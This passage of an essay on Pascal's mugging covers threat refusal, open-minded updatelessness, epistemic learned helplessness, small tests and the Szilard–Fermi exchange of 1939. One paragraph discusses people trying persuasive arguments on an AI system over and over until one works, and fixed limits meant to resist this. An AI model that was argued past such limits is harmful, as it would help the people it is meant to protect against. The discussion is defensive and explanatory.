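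Now suppose the claimants are muggers who say they have magic powers. There is one chance in a billion that a genuine one turns up in a given year, and paying him would save 10²⁰ lives. If the number of claimants rises from ten to 1,000, the probability that any particular one is genuine falls from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹², but a rule of paying them all still saves 10¹¹ expected lives a year. Even with a billion claimants, the rule would cost only five cents per expected life saved, so the stakes outweigh its cost, as they did for a single payment.

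Nobody can pay a billion people, so the listener has to compare the muggers with other uses for her money. Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* that anyone worried about the fate of the world should be able to find something with more than a tiny chance of affecting it. If five dollars spent elsewhere had one chance in a billion of saving the same 10²⁰ people, it would do 1,000 times as much expected good as paying one of the 1,000 muggers. This is a good answer when the stakes are the same, but a mugger can get round it by naming a larger number, unless the listener caps the value of outcomes or lowers her prior in proportion to the stakes.

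Looking at the whole class is more useful for separating small chances that matter from those that don't. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses voting as an example. Suppose a vote has one chance in a million of deciding an election, and the better party is worth $1,000 to each of ten million people. The vote is worth a tenth of a cent to the voter but $10,000 to everyone together. If she ignored one-in-a-million chances, she would stay at home, yet if everyone like her did the same, the result could easily change. By contrast, paying every mugger for a century would, at the rate just assumed, have one chance in ten million of saving anybody.

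This comparison explains why a person can refuse muggers without also giving up voting, seat belts and fire inspections, but it doesn't persuade someone who cares only about expected value and puts no limit on it.

### Refusing threats in advance

Threats differ from offers because refusing them can reduce the number of real threats. Suppose visitors demand $100 from a shopkeeper and threaten to break a window that would cost $500 to replace. If he believes them, paying is cheaper each time. But suppose a shopkeeper known for paying gets 20 such visits a year and pays $2,000 in total. One known for refusing gets two visits and loses one window. Refusing saves $1,500 a year, and it remains the better policy as long as it leads to fewer than four broken windows a year.

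The shopkeeper's policy of refusing to pay deters threats only if the people making them know about it and want money more than they want to break windows. He also has to stick to it when a visitor is holding a brick, even though paying would then be cheaper.

If beings outside the simulation threatened only people they expected to pay, a listener could prevent real threats by refusing. But she would have to be extremely sure of this, because with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even a tiny chance that refusing causes more deaths than it prevents is enough to reverse the calculation. Opposite hypotheses failed to cancel for the same reason.

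### A possibility discovered after the commitment

Anyone who commits to a policy in advance may later learn something that would have led them to choose differently. Macé, Clifton and Kollin study this problem in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. One driver, Alice, faces a predictor who moves first and foresees perfectly how she would respond to either move. She gets −1 if he keeps going ("dares") and she swerves, −10 if they crash, and 0 if he swerves and she dares.

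If Alice's policy is to swerve when her opponent dares, he will dare, and she gets −1. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he will foresee this and swerve, and she gets 0. So the best policy beforehand is always to dare. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it sticks to the policy that was best from its original standpoint, even when later observations make a different action look better.

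Some predictors may be crazy and dare regardless of what Alice would do. If the prior probability that a predictor is crazy is p, always daring has an expected value of −10p, while swerving whenever the predictor dares has an expected value of −1. So Alice should commit to daring only if p is below 0.1.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She commits to daring, and the predictor dares anyway, which she had thought impossible. It occurs to her that he may be crazy. A closed-minded Alice ignores this and dares as planned. An open-minded Alice asks what prior she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best with that prior. If she settles on a prior of one half, always daring would have been worth −5, so she swerves.

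She doesn't update this prior on the fact that he dared. If she thinks the prior should have been one in twenty, always daring was worth −0.5, so she keeps going. But a normal predictor would have foreseen that and swerved, so the man racing towards her must be crazy and she is certain to crash. An updateless agent accepts the crash, hard as that is when she can see the other car, because the same policy works in the other 19 cases out of 20.

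A normal predictor can also exploit open-mindedness. If he knows that daring will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, he dares. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded driver would have got 0. Macé and colleagues describe another policy, in which she ignores a discovery whenever reconsidering would let her be manipulated in this way. This gets her 0 against normal predictors, but she crashes into every crazy one, so if half of them are crazy she averages −5. They also show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its new prior. They prefer following the best policy, which seems right in this example, because losing 1 to a manipulator is much better than an even chance of losing 10.

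Whether to keep a commitment depends mostly on the prior given to the new hypothesis, though. Suppose a listener has resolved never to give in to threats, and a mugger tells her that his threat comes from outside the simulation, a possibility she hadn't considered when she made her resolution. If she thinks she should have given this story a tiny share of the probability she reserved for unheard stories, she will still refuse at moderate stakes. If she gives every new hypothesis a probability of one half, anyone who can invent a new one can talk her out of any commitment. Macé and colleagues explain when to reconsider a commitment and call the figure of one half unrealistic, but they leave open how to choose priors.

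Closed-mindedness has a difficulty too, because the old plan may call for an action that turns out to be impossible. Still, Macé and colleagues describe conditions under which an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded. Keeping an open mind may take too much computation. Other agents may find a simple fixed policy easier to predict, which makes it a better deterrent. Or the agent may expect further thinking to lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse.

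The proposal came out of a concern about AI systems. If an agent gains an advantage by committing before its rivals do, it has a reason to commit early, before it has thought of everything relevant. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, later defended the open-minded approach and applied it to AI alignment. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.)

### Declining to act on an argument one cannot fault

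Many people expect that further thinking could lead them astray, especially if someone cleverer is guiding it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander recalls reading *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history, which seemed obviously correct to him. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been taken in, but the rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him again.

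Alexander got out by reading other cranks, who were also persuasive but contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, a third to a lost Ice Age civilisation, and a fourth to waves from a meteor strike. If four incompatible theories all seem practically proven, at least three of the apparent proofs must be bad. Alexander could therefore tell that his judgement was unreliable without finding the mistake in any of them. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe, and if someone offers him a brilliant argument about the Bronze Age, he agrees that it makes sense but doesn't change his mind.

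His justification is Bayesian. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing to him as true ones, the likelihood ratio of a convincing argument is 1, and he should keep his prior. That is sound, but he goes further and says he refuses to admit even the slightest possibility that the other person is right. This doesn't follow, because his prior needn't be zero.

A listener who keeps her prior is still vulnerable to Pascal's mugger, because he needs her to give his claim only a tiny probability. She also has to decline the argument that she should multiply that probability by the stakes and act on the product. Alexander declines it too. He says he has never heard a coherent answer to Pascal's mugging and has never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

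Alexander acknowledges that the policy has costs. People who reject whatever sounds weird will reject true ideas if they grew up among people who found those ideas weird, and in some circles one such idea is that astrology doesn't work. He thinks people who don't follow the policy are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. He applies the policy only to subjects that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He also admires the compromise doctors have made, which is to ignore exciting new studies until repeated trials and reviews have confirmed them.

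Salamon (2010) argues in *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* that people can avoid much of this drawback. She compares explicit reasoning to a friend who is often wrong. His advice is dangerous to people who don't know his weaknesses, but those who do can listen to it and discount it. She recommends finding the weaknesses by looking at track records, including how one's own theories have worked out compared with habit, intuition and expert opinion. She concedes in a footnote that, according to some studies, people can't discount bad advice this way, though she thinks keeping track of when the friend has been right should help.

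Salamon also advises people to notice when they can predict a change in their own beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks a business scheme has a 10 per cent chance of being sound, but expects to be 60 per cent sure of it after tomorrow's sales presentation. If she trusts the presentation to be informative, she should already be about 60 per cent sure. If she expects it to mislead her, she can decide tonight not to sign anything tomorrow, even though she can't yet identify a flaw in the talk.

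A person can also laugh at the mugger and walk on, but Yudkowsky feared that an AI would lack this reflex. A human servant might notice that his instructions were unreasonable, but Yudkowsky pointed out in *Pascal's Mugging* that an AI is its code, with nothing separate from the code to check it.

Anthropic has tried to give its Claude models a limited version of this caution. The constitution it published for them in January 2026 sets a few fixed limits, such as never helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. The models are to keep to these limits even when an argument for crossing them seems compelling, including one they came up with themselves. They may grant that the argument is interesting and still decline, much as Alexander does with Velikovsky. An AI system has a stronger reason for such a rule than he has, because people can try arguments on it over and over,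 and even one that rarely works will probably work eventually. But a mistaken limit is also hard to correct by argument, which is a reason to keep the list short.

### Asking for proof and starting small

A listener who can't judge an argument may still be able to judge a result. She could make it a rule to ask every claimant for some security, such as the watch that Pascal's mugger could have left. Suppose an honest person can meet this demand with a dollar's worth of trouble, while a liar has to spend eight dollars to fake it. Liars will then have no reason to try for a payment of five dollars, but they will for a payment of twenty.

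Liars can prepare for a fixed demand once and reuse the result, a weakness that doesn't show up in a single case. If she always asks for a letter from the hospital, a gang that spends $2,000 on a convincing forgery and copies it for free will recover the money after 400 payments. She can make this less profitable by changing what she asks for.

She can also start with small amounts. Bostrom's mugger first offered to bring back double the contents of Pascal's wallet. Pascal could have lent him one livre and waited a day. If the man returned with two, Pascal could lend him those, then four, then eight, and so on. Since Pascal would be risking only his original livre and what the man had already paid him, he would be one livre worse off whenever the mugger disappeared. A swindler would gain nothing extra by repaying the first few loans, since he would have to hand over seven livres of his own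 before he could run off with eight. Pascal would lose this protection if he tested the man with one livre and then trusted him with the whole wallet.

A listener can run a small test only if the claim has a small version and the listener can see the outcome. Even then, a man who returns two livres may not have 20,000. Nobody can check whether people in another universe are still alive, and a disaster that would happen only once allows no trial runs. Sometimes, though, part of a frightening claim is easy to test.

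### The remote possibility of 1939

In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard heard that uranium nuclei split when they absorb a neutron. He realised that the fragments should give off more neutrons. Enough neutrons could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction, which might make atomic bombs possible. He expected war and wanted to keep the idea from the Germans, so he asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to speak to Enrico Fermi, who was also working in New York.

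Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that Fermi's response was "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and when Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent wasn't remote if they might die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying of pneumonia.

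In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky thinks the mistake was Fermi's ten per cent, so he doesn't treat the exchange as a case for multiplying small probabilities by large stakes. Nobody had demonstrated a chain reaction, but a demonstration wasn't to be expected yet even if chain reactions were possible, and ruling them out would have required some new physical fact. He suspects Fermi was playing the solemn doubter and made the number up. If Fermi had foreseen Rabi's answer, he might have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand.

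Yudkowsky criticizes people who have learned not to act on tiny probabilities but still use clever arguments to make probabilities tiny. A common way to do this is to list everything that has to go right and leave out the alternatives. If a project has ten necessary steps and each gets a 50 per cent chance, the whole project has about one chance in a thousand. If each step can be completed in several ways, and so has a 90 per cent chance, the project has a 35 per cent chance. Someone who makes the first estimate and then ignores small probabilities will never act, however dangerous the world is. Yudkowsky therefore tests any rule for high-stakes claims by asking whether people who followed it would fail to act if the planet were actually in danger.

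The history supports him only in part. According to Szilard, Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently and had already discussed it at a private meeting in Washington. Fermi also set up his own experiment to look for the neutrons. So he wasn't ignoring the possibility, and Rabi's message to him was mainly a request for secrecy. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) also describes secrecy as one of their early disagreements. Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

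It also isn't clear that ten per cent was unreasonable. The chain reaction turned out to be possible, but so will about one in ten of the things a well-calibrated person gives a ten per cent chance. Szilard had looked for a suitable element for years, and in December 1938, just before he heard about uranium, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he couldn't make the process work. Later in 1939, he and Fermi thought uranium and water would sustain a reaction, until a visiting physicist, George Placzek, showed them they were wrong. We also know about the conversation mainly from Szilard, who was arguing against Fermi. But Szilard had a specific physical reason to expect neutrons, since the fragments would be too heavy for their electric charge, and his account gives no reason for Fermi's number.

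They could look for the neutrons without first settling the probability. Szilard needed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium. His wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was that the experiment would work, so he borrowed the money from a less wealthy inventor. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn ran the experiment at Columbia University and saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Even at Fermi's ten per cent, the experiment was an excellent use of $2,000, but a rule of paying only for near-certainties would have prevented it.

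The experiment couldn't settle the argument about secrecy. Szilard still wanted to withhold the results and Fermi still wanted to publish them. Then a French group announced in *Nature* that it had found the neutrons too, and the Columbia physicists published their own results in April. Byers writes that it took Fermi another two years to believe that anyone could build a bomb. The first self-sustaining chain reaction took place in Chicago on 2 December 1942, in a reactor that Fermi and Szilard had designed.
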